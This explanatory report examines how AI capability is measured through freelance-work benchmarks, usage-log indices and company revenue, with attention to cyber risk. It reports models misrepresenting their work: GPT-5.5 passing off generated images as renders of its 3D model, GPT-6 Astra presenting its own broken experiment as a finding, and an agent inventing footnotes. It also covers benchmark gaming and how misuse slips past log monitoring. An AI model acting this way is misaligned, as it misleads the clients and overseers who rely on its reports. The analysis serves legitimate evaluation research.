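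### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built their test from projects that freelancers on the marketplace Upwork had already finished for clients. The two organizations started with 550 projects and kept 240, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Clients had paid about $144,000 for these, or $600 each on average, though half cost $200 or less. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours.

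One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus photorealistic images in two colors of gold. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a voiceover. The collection leans heavily towards design, video, audio and architecture because its creators needed results that a grader could view or hear in a web browser. They excluded projects that involve physical work or direct contact with clients, and projects whose results take months to judge.

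Three graders each compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. A project passes if a majority say yes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale AI reports that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but this doesn't show that its graders are more reliable. High agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

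At launch, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Nearly half of the failures involved poor-quality work, some of it "child-like", and more than a third involved incomplete work such as truncated videos. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. By July 2026, scores had reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5.

Part of that rise may come from better elicitation. In the first round, models had one hour and $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticizes each draft as a demanding client would, for the first to revise. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per token. The published scores don't include an older model with all of these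 advantages, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models. More time doesn't fully explain the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the testers had already extended the time limit considerably before they ran Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%.

### Fifteen, twenty and thirty-eight projects

Scale AI says it scores models on 230 private projects, but its published automation rates match whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240. If it is 240, graders accepted 15 projects from GPT-5.5, 20 from Opus 4.8 and 38 from Fable 5. These counts are small, and the leaderboard gives no confidence intervals for the automation rates.

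If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar freelance work, the 95% interval runs from about 3.8% to 10.1% for GPT-5.5, from 5.5% to 12.5% for Opus 4.8, and from 11.8% to 21.0% for Fable 5. The test barely distinguishes GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.8, because if they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly four times in ten. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is much more convincing, because chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 times.

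These calculations treat the models' results as independent, but all the models attempted the same projects, so a project-by-project comparison would probably be more precise. But the intervals also leave out grading mistakes. A handful of those could reorder the lower half of the leaderboard, because so few projects were accepted (six for the 2.5% at launch and ten for Opus 4.6's 4.2%). Before Fable 5, the automation rate was good evidence that models failed at nearly all of this work, but it did not reliably show which model failed least.

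### An automated judge that overrated new models

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an AI agent. The agent opened both pieces of work in real applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team set the agent's passing threshold so that, across four older models, it passed about the same share of projects as human graders did (3.3%). They then ran it on two models that hadn't been used to set the threshold.

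| Model | Human graders | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3× |

The judge still ranked the models roughly correctly, but it put the share of these projects that AI could do at nearly a fifth when the true figure was under a tenth.

In one task, a client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and examine the shapes. The Center for AI Safety observes that using professional software is among current agents' weakest skills, so an AI judge has the same weakness as the AI worker.

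That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a cheap, frequently updated indicator, because a judge calibrated on last year's models may not work on this year's. Here the error appeared on the models people most wanted to know about. Model judges are common elsewhere. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval in which Gemini 3 Pro compares the models' work. Brand and Burnham note that this version doesn't use the human professionals' work, so it can rank models but can't show how often any of them matches a person.

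### Training for the test

Developers have an opportunity to game GDPval because the 220 tasks behind its published scores are public. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could improve the model's GDPval performance, and succeeded. OpenAI presents this as a way to make models more useful, and it may well be, but the result also shows that a developer can raise the score by training for it. The Remote Labor Index is better protected, since only ten of its projects are public.

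Web access can also let models find answers online. Some freelancers' finished work is online, so the Remote Labor Index blocks the pages where it appears, though copies may exist elsewhere. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of them are set on a date that has since passed. One is to write an outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier for a model that can look up what happened.

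GDPval's graders weren't told which work came from a model, but they could have guessed from its style. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognized these signs could have scored the work higher or lower because a model wrote it. OpenAI did, however, publish a result in which a competitor won, which counts in favor of a test it designed and paid for itself.

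A company can make a trend look smoother than it is without manipulating the tests themselves, by choosing which tests to report, which rivals to include and when to drop a test. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* points out that several of OpenAI's tables for that launch have no figures for competing models, which limits comparison. Independent testing with private tasks and human graders is the obvious remedy, but it is slow and expensive.

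### Why Epoch would reject a 65% score

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), an Epoch AI researcher gave AI agents three of his regular tasks: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and copying a finished article from Google Docs into two publishing systems. The agents failed at all three. The web page worked, but many of its forecasts differed vastly from the original's. In the copying task, which takes a person two hours, one agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

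More broadly, the essay argues that GDPval fell short as a leading indicator of automation, because models matched professionals on it while the economic effects stayed small. But the effects could also be small because companies are slow to adopt AI. The tasks that models failed are better evidence that a fully specified assignment is easier than the job it came from.

By October 2026 Epoch had turned the idea into a formal test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data-center research and experiment planning. Each of six models got roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help.

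In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items for a task. The rubrics used the same standards as for a human employee. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The missing 35% can also be the most important part. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager could find a clear question, working code and a neat write-up, but the conclusion would still be wrong. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to understand.

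Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test challenging but lowers the average score, so a reader who follows only the average will underestimate progress.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, even though those two topped its general capability index.

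### What office work shares with an attack

So far this evidence covers ordinary jobs and is only loosely connected to threat-relevant skills. GDPval's 44 occupations include software developers, pharmacists and nurses, but no security specialists or laboratory scientists. The other test's freelance projects, such as redesigning engagement rings, have little to do with pathogens. Both tests exclude physical work, which was part of why the novices in the laboratory trial failed, so even a perfect score would show almost nothing about whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

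The case for a link to hacking is stronger. A model that takes over a company network has to work alone on a computer for many hours, keep track of what it has tried, use unfamiliar software, and notice when something has gone wrong. Those abilities also matter in a 29-hour freelance project. Brand and Burnham suggest that a realistic test should include clutter, and they describe APEX-Agents, which puts models in file systems full of duplicates and unrelated projects. An intruder on someone else's network faces similar clutter, but GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model only the files it needs.

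Project length doesn't seem to be what limits models on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety checked whether models do worse on projects that take people longer, as they generally do in coding, and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Models can finish hours' worth of human coding in minutes, but they still can't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game. A low automation rate may therefore reflect trouble with images and sound more than trouble with long tasks. That weakness may matter less for attackers, who rarely need photorealistic images and work mostly with text.

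Attackers also face a different standard of success. A client judges one finished product, whereas an attacker can discard dozens of failures and needs only one attempt to work, provided nobody notices the others. Fable 5's 15.8% automation rate could mean that the model has a 15.8% chance of success on each attempt at any project, or that it always succeeds on about one project in six and never on the rest. In the first case, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.158)^10, or about 82%. In the second, retrying is useless. The headline rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can't show how dangerous a model would be in the hands of a patient attacker.

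Attackers also get clearer feedback. They can tell whether a stolen password works by trying it, whereas Astra had no such signal that its experiment was broken.

The order of events suggests that job scores would have been a poor warning of dangerous cyber capability. When Claude Mythos Preview first beat the UK AI Security Institute's early cyber range in April 2026, the best published automation rate was about 4%. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview had no published automation rate of its own. The evidence from GPT-6.2 Astra is more direct, because the same model took both kinds of test. In November it fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, and on December 1 the institute reported its perfect record on the hardened Zero Energy network.

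### Too few models to compare

We could settle the question by checking many models to see whether those with higher job scores are also better at hacking, but the published data fall well short of that. The table below combines general scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with automation rates and hacking results. Some of the general scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. AutomationBench is one of the work tests that OpenAI reports. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and the Cyber ECI is Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks. A dash marks a missing score.

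| Model | General index | Automation rate | AutomationBench | ExploitGym | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 161.7 (Pro version) | 6.3% | – | – | 162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 8.3% | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% | 17.4% | 28.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | 18.1% | 30.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 162 | – | 26.9% | 22.0% | – |
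| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 31.4% | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | – | 41.4% | 42.4% | 171 |

Only Fable 5 has its own general score, automation rate and hacking result. GPT-5.5 also has all three if we use the general score of its Pro version, but the table has no hacking test that both models took. So we can't tell from these figures whether automation rates correlate with hacking skill.

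The automation rate may provide information that the general index doesn't. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are less than a point apart on the index, yet graders accepted two and a half times as many projects from Fable 5 as from GPT-5.5. Fable 5's larger budget could account for some of that difference.

Five models have scores on both AutomationBench and ExploitGym. The correlation between the two is about 0.66, but it falls to about −0.2 without Astra, which does very well on both. No serious safety decision should depend on a correlation that comes almost entirely from one model. Epoch's office tasks are also evidence against a relationship, because Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on them even though Astra scored 12 points higher on ExploitGym.

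Even the general scores aren't fixed. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave Astra 169 on the index, three points higher than Lee's figure for the same model. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index on November 4, according to its *Our latest work*. A week later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2. Anyone who compares that score with the ones in the table risks mistaking a change in method for a change in the model.

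### Cybersecurity and biology as paid work

A more direct solution is to include the dangerous fields in the job test. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they chose fields where the strongest models should matter most, and left out large parts of the economy such as government and real estate. The fields include cybersecurity, biology, AI alignment and "recursive self-improvement" (AI that does AI research), as well as law, finance and chip design.

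The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12% on the test. Later that month GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3%, with Fable 5.2 second at 16.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fifth at 10.9%. Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is about six of the 206 tasks, so it could easily be luck. If the tasks were split evenly among the fields, each field would have about 19, too few to tell similar models apart in cybersecurity or biology alone.

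Safeguards also distort scores in the fields most relevant to dangerous capability. Kan and colleagues say that filters sometimes block models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers the overall scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, but probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more often. Its rank is therefore weak evidence that Google had the most dangerous biology model.

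The safeguards also change between versions. GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself refuses some tasks that the earlier filters would have blocked. To avoid these problems, SemiAnalysis also publishes a ranking that leaves out the three affected fields. That is a reasonable way to compare models for commercial work, but it omits the part of the test most clearly connected to harm. The full ranking measures what a paying customer can get a model to do, which is useful because many attackers will be customers too. To measure the underlying skill, a developer would have to run the same cybersecurity and biology tasks with the safeguards switched off.

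## Indices built from usage logs

Unlike job tests, usage logs record what customers ask models to do, and AI companies now publish summaries of these logs. A well-documented example is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models. Anthropic designed the index to study jobs and productivity, and some of its privacy rules make it poor at detecting dangerous use.

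### From conversations to job tasks

For its January report, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer service, and a million records from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples cover November 13 to 20, 2025. Each API record is a single request and its answer, because nothing in the data links a request to earlier ones. A long coding job therefore appears as many small, seemingly unrelated requests.

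Anthropic's economists don't read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that reads them, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers and groups the similar ones.
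3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The tool discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.

The tool correctly categorized 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough for frequent updates.

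For the index, Claude also matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. The most common match in November was "modifying software to correct errors", accounting for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and a tenth of API records. O*NET's official categories let economists compare usage with wages and employment, but they are coarse. Debugging can include both fixing a typo in a program and rebuilding a whole codebase, and it could also include repairing an intruder's attack tool.

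### Five measures, all estimated by Claude

The January report added five measures, which Anthropic calls economic primitives. Some combine several questions, so the table gives one figure for each measure. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Measure | What Claude estimates | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Skill | Years of schooling needed to understand the request | 12.2 | – |
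| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46% work | 74% work |
| Autonomy | How much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5 | about 3.5 | lower |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% | 49% |

Success falls as tasks get harder. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 70% for tasks that need less than a high school education and 66% for college-level tasks. Task length made a bigger difference in the API data, where success dropped from about 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks that would take a person five hours or more. The line fitted to the API data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. The Claude.ai line would cross 50% at about 19 hours, by extrapolation.

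METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models on fixed sets of software tasks, puts the same 50% success point at two hours for Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of these conversations according to Anthropic's summary of the report. The Claude.ai figure is nearly ten times as long, but this doesn't mean METR underestimated the model, because Claude.ai users break work into steps, correct mistakes along the way, and choose tasks they expect to go well. Anthropic acknowledges that a stronger model might not improve these figures at all, because users may respond by bringing it harder versions of the same tasks.

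Claude is also grading its own work. Anthropic compared its ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and says only that the measures are directionally correct. The success rate also depends heavily on the standard used. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. When users had at least intermediate expertise, Claude judged 91–92% of sessions at least partly successful. Only 28–33% were full successes backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. The stricter figure is the better indicator of skill, especially since the Center for AI Safety's automated judge overrated newer models by more than a factor of two.

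### An average that fell as the models improved

Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations for its March report from February 5 to 12, when the company had already released Opus 4.5 and was releasing Opus 4.6. METR's 50% point was about five hours for Opus 4.5, up from two for Sonnet 4.5, yet the average task on Claude.ai had become slightly less demanding. The average hourly wage of US workers who do the same tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90, the schooling needed to understand a request fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need fell by about two minutes.

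A wave of new sign-ups brought more casual users, who asked about things like sports results and the weather, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Programmers were also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, whose traffic goes through the API. These changes reduced the share of Claude.ai conversations devoted to the ten most common tasks from 24% to 19%, so that drop is almost no evidence of what the models could do.

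The average length of the tasks users bring to a model can fall even as the model improves. In a hypothetical service, technical users bring long tasks, and casual users bring tasks that would take a person half an hour. If the company releases a better model between two quarters and many more casual users join, their shorter tasks can lower the average.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
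| Technical conversations | 800, averaging 4 hours | 800, averaging 5 hours |
| Casual conversations | 200, averaging 0.5 hours | 1,200, averaging 0.5 hours |
| Longest task the model completes | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Average task | 3.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Average with the first quarter's mix of users | 3.3 hours | 4.1 hours |

The model's best performance doubles and technical users give it harder work, but the average task gets 30% shorter. Anyone who treated the average as a measure of capability would conclude that the model had got worse. The last row shows a partial remedy that statisticians use for price indices, which is to hold the mix of users constant and let only their tasks change. It works only if the company can sort users into groups that stay comparable.

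The estimated value of the average session in Anthropic's Claude Code, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The average wage for Claude.ai tasks fell during part of that period. The two measures differ, but a reader who saw figures for only one product would misjudge the direction of the trend.

User mix affects usage data for other companies' models as well as Claude. Anthropic reports that its data show the same pattern as a Microsoft study of AI use, which found that schoolwork is more common in lower-income countries and leisure use in richer ones. This agreement isn't evidence that either company's models have a particular skill, but it does suggest that expansion into a new country could shift an index with no change in the model.

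### Why dangerous use drops out

Tamkin and colleagues state that their tool is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. The privacy thresholds make rare misuse even harder to find. In the January report, a group of similar requests had to contain at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts to be kept. Suppose 20 criminals with one account each produced 5,000 of the million sampled conversations, all about breaking into hospitals. They would have ten times the required conversations but 230 too few accounts, so the tool would drop their requests or fold them into a broader group.

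Anthropic deliberately removes other misuse. For its geographic analysis, it excluded conversations that its systems had flagged as possible violations of its rules, and it left out Wyoming and the Seychelles entirely because so much of their traffic that week was abusive. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters often mistook harmless programming questions about security or networking for harmful ones. If the filters still made that mistake in 2025, the exclusions also removed some of the legitimate work that most resembles hacking.

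Some dangerous requests never get far enough to be informative, because Claude refuses or Anthropic bans the account. Others look innocent, because an attacker can claim to be a student or split a project among several companies' models so that no single log contains the whole plan.

Anthropic's safety staff can see more than the public because, when they run the tool to look for misuse, they switch off the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation. This private analysis could be a much better indicator of misuse than the published index, but outsiders can't inspect it.

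Even when alarming activity appears in usage logs, its meaning is often unclear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved hiding backdoors in ordinary-looking software to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many of these apparent thefts were tests of the model, so a rise in them might reflect only more testing by safety researchers.

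The size of a group is also unreliable. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude tends to exaggerate when asked to describe harm, and that two runs on the same data produce different groups. The appendix advises researchers not to use the groups to estimate how common a harm is.

### How long people let the model work

The most promising measures of threat-relevant skill track delegation, because a network intrusion requires hours of work without human help. In Claude Code, Anthropic can time each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds through late 2025 and early 2026. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

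The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It also infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, the longest turns are closer to a lower bound on the model's capability than to a measurement of it.

Even this measure can shift when the mix of users changes. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled. Suppose newcomers contribute as many turns as existing users, and all the newcomers' turns are short. The top 0.1% of all turns is then the top 0.2% of the existing users' turns, so the cutoff falls even though nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic could avoid this by following a fixed group of experienced users.

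Speed is a harder problem because a better model may finish the same job sooner, which shortens the turn. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, so a ranking by running time alone would make the newer model look less capable. An index needs to pair running time with an estimate of how long the work would take a person and evidence that the work succeeded.

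Autonomy ratings have a similar weakness, because they depend on the product as well as the model. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, the median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, the company's agent for office work, but only one prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions used the strongest models far more often, but the gap in autonomy persisted among sessions that ran Sonnet.

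Data from inside the company avoid some of these problems, since the employees and their work change less than the public does. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That ratio partly reflects how many agents each person runs at once. Harder tasks, more success and less help are together much stronger evidence of growing skill, and a developer could collect this evidence on unreleased models.

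METR is trying something similar with ordinary users. In a pilot run by Anthropic, it studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from a period that included a model release. It compared Claude's estimates of how long each task would take without AI with how long the task took with different models. Anthropic says early results suggest that newer models save more time. This is the right comparison to make, but users may still give the newer model different work.

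Delegation data are less useful for biology. By November 2025, people had used Claude for half of the tasks that O*NET lists for microbiologists, but not for the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time. A later study, from November 5, 2026, looked at 207,049 research sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. Growth in data analysis would be weak evidence of skill at laboratory work.

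### Slow adoption and late reports

People usually take a long time to make full use of a new technology. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but much of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around the motors. Computers followed a similar path. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The GDPval paper uses this kind of history to argue for testing models before they are adopted.

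Claude has spread faster than important technologies of the 20th century, which, according to research Anthropic cites, took around 50 years to spread fully across the United States. In January, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person could even out across the states in two to five years, but in March it revised this to five to nine. Widespread use also doesn't mean that people use everything the model can do, as the deployment overhang shows. Criminals may adopt a new capability much sooner than the average customer because they don't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a legal department's approval. An index of typical use could therefore lag well behind use by criminals, who matter most for security.

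Publication adds further delay. The January report appeared eight weeks after its sample ended, and the sample came just before the release of Opus 4.5. The March report took about six weeks. For June, Anthropic switched to sampling some conversations every day, which makes faster updates possible. Daily sampling also reveals noise that a one-week sample averages out, such as the rise in personal use from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. But in mid-November 2026, Anthropic's page for the index still listed June 26 as its last update, although the company had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 since then.

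### Who chooses the sample

Anthropic decides which products to sample, which accounts to exclude, what questions Claude answers and which results to publish. Nothing in its reports suggests that it has used this control to make its models look safer, but routine choices can also shift the figures. For example, Anthropic changed the model that classifies conversations from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between two reports. It has found that different models can classify the same data differently, though usually not by much.

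The pilot that included METR also involved groups at Stanford and Oxford. All three designed their own studies and were free to publish unflattering findings, but Anthropic ran the analysis, kept the raw conversations and had the final say on what data to share. It altered or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study. The redactions for misuse covered descriptions of how users got around safeguards. It is sensible to keep these from would-be imitators, but a risk assessor would want to see them.

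Outsiders could try to manipulate the results by planting conversations. Anthropic considers this impractical because the planted conversations would have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough group and pass human review, and the planter wouldn't know the sampling dates in advance. With continuous sampling, the planter wouldn't need to know the dates, but shifting the results noticeably would still be expensive because there is so much traffic.

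A company has far easier ways to change the numbers. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards whenever more than 0.1% of conversations involved offensive hacking. The company could get under the limit by relabeling some of those conversations as security testing, or by adding millions of free users who ask for recipes. The second method wouldn't require a false statement, and the number of people hacking with the model would stay the same.

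## Revenue, spending and dollar values

Revenue is attractive as an indicator because customers will stop paying for a model that is no use to them, even if its developer has raised its benchmark score by training it on the benchmark's questions. Free users also don't affect revenue, whereas their requests for recipes can lower the share of hacking in a company's usage logs.

In Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) argue that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic "puts a real-world handle on the usefulness of today's AI". Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. They argue that its rapid growth shows AI has become substantially more useful than it was a few months earlier, but they don't claim that revenue measures skill at hacking or biology. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025)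 makes a more modest claim, presenting revenue and usage as a way to track how AI is already affecting the world.

### From $2 billion to $131 billion

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | – | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | – | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion (end of July) | $105 billion |
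| Latest | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $81 billion (end of October) | about $131 billion |

The first four rows come from You and Bye. The latest Anthropic figure is from the company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). The OpenAI figure is from a *Wall Street Journal* source cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The source said revenue had barely moved in two months and was 20% below what the company had hoped for.

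Few people expected growth like this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including those of superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, annualized revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
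| Largest AI company, annualized revenue | *AI 2027* scenario | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Annualized revenue of frontier AI companies | Todd | $225 billion by end of 2026 | Probably lower |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |

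Todd's own forecasts are the most useful here. Revenue was the only measure on which he thought he might have been too optimistic. To reach his forecast of $225 billion by the end of December, the two companies' revenue would have to grow by about 70% from their latest figures. Models had already scored nearly three times his forecast on FrontierMath, with months left in the forecast period. One person's forecasts are a small sample, but they show that revenue can lag expectations in the same year that a measured skill far exceeds them.

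### Growth with no change in skill

Revenue is price times volume, and both can change while the model's skill stays the same. If a company cuts its price per token by 60% and customers respond by using three times as many tokens, revenue becomes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times what it was, a 20% increase. If usage only doubled, revenue would fall by 20%.

Real prices are falling even faster than that, by 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI in September 2026. At that rate, customers have to buy 13 times as much every year to keep revenue level, and they seem willing to. Ramp's *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI* reports that average monthly spending on AI tokens through its platform has grown 13-fold, although pundits had expected it to level off. But spending on tokens doesn't show whether the tokens were used for harder work or for more of the same work.

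You and Bye distinguish between growth from progress (better models) and growth from diffusion (more people using existing models). They write that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

The best example of revenue reflecting progress is the surge in early 2026. Coding agents seem to have crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than tripled in one quarter. Revenue followed within a few months, as advocates of this measure would hope. OpenAI's earlier surge, from about $28 million in revenue in 2022 to $1 billion annualized in 2023, is harder to interpret. It followed the launch of ChatGPT, and came partly from a better model (GPT-4) and partly from a chat window that anyone could use.

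Anthropic's accounts also suggest that customers are finding more for the models to do. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Most of the growth therefore appears to have come from existing customers spending more. They could be giving better models harder jobs or buying the same tool for many more employees.

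A shortage of computing capacity can also hold revenue down, because a company can't bill for requests it lacks the chips to answer. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which costs it significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Companies usually pay such a premium only when they are short of capacity. When new data centers open, revenue may jump because the company can serve customers who were waiting.

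Revenue from subscriptions and contracts is slow to reflect changes in how useful a model is. A subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays the same whether the model saves ten minutes or ten days, and a business that has committed to a year's spending keeps paying after a better rival comes out. Revenue from usage-based pricing rises and falls sooner when usefulness changes.

### One company with two revenues

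Annualizing also adds noise. Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13, then adds a month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12. If one customer ran a single $100 million project in those 28 days, it would add $1.3 billion to the annualized figure, even if the customer never ran another. Anthropic warns in its filing that holidays can move the figure, and that it can include money from customers later found to have broken the company's usage rules. Some of the revenue may therefore come from misuse, but readers can't tell how much.

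The ordinary accounting figure is steadier than the run rate but older. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, while the run rate at the end of October was $81 billion. Both are correct, and they differ because they cover different periods and the company was growing quickly.

The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic reports these sales gross, so if a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud platform, it records the full $100 and treats the platform's cut as an expense. OpenAI reports certain sales net, recording only its own share. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), a source familiar with Anthropic's finances said that net reporting would lower its figure by 6–10%. That correction is small compared with the $25 billion gap, but larger than some of the differences between models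 that people try to infer from revenue.

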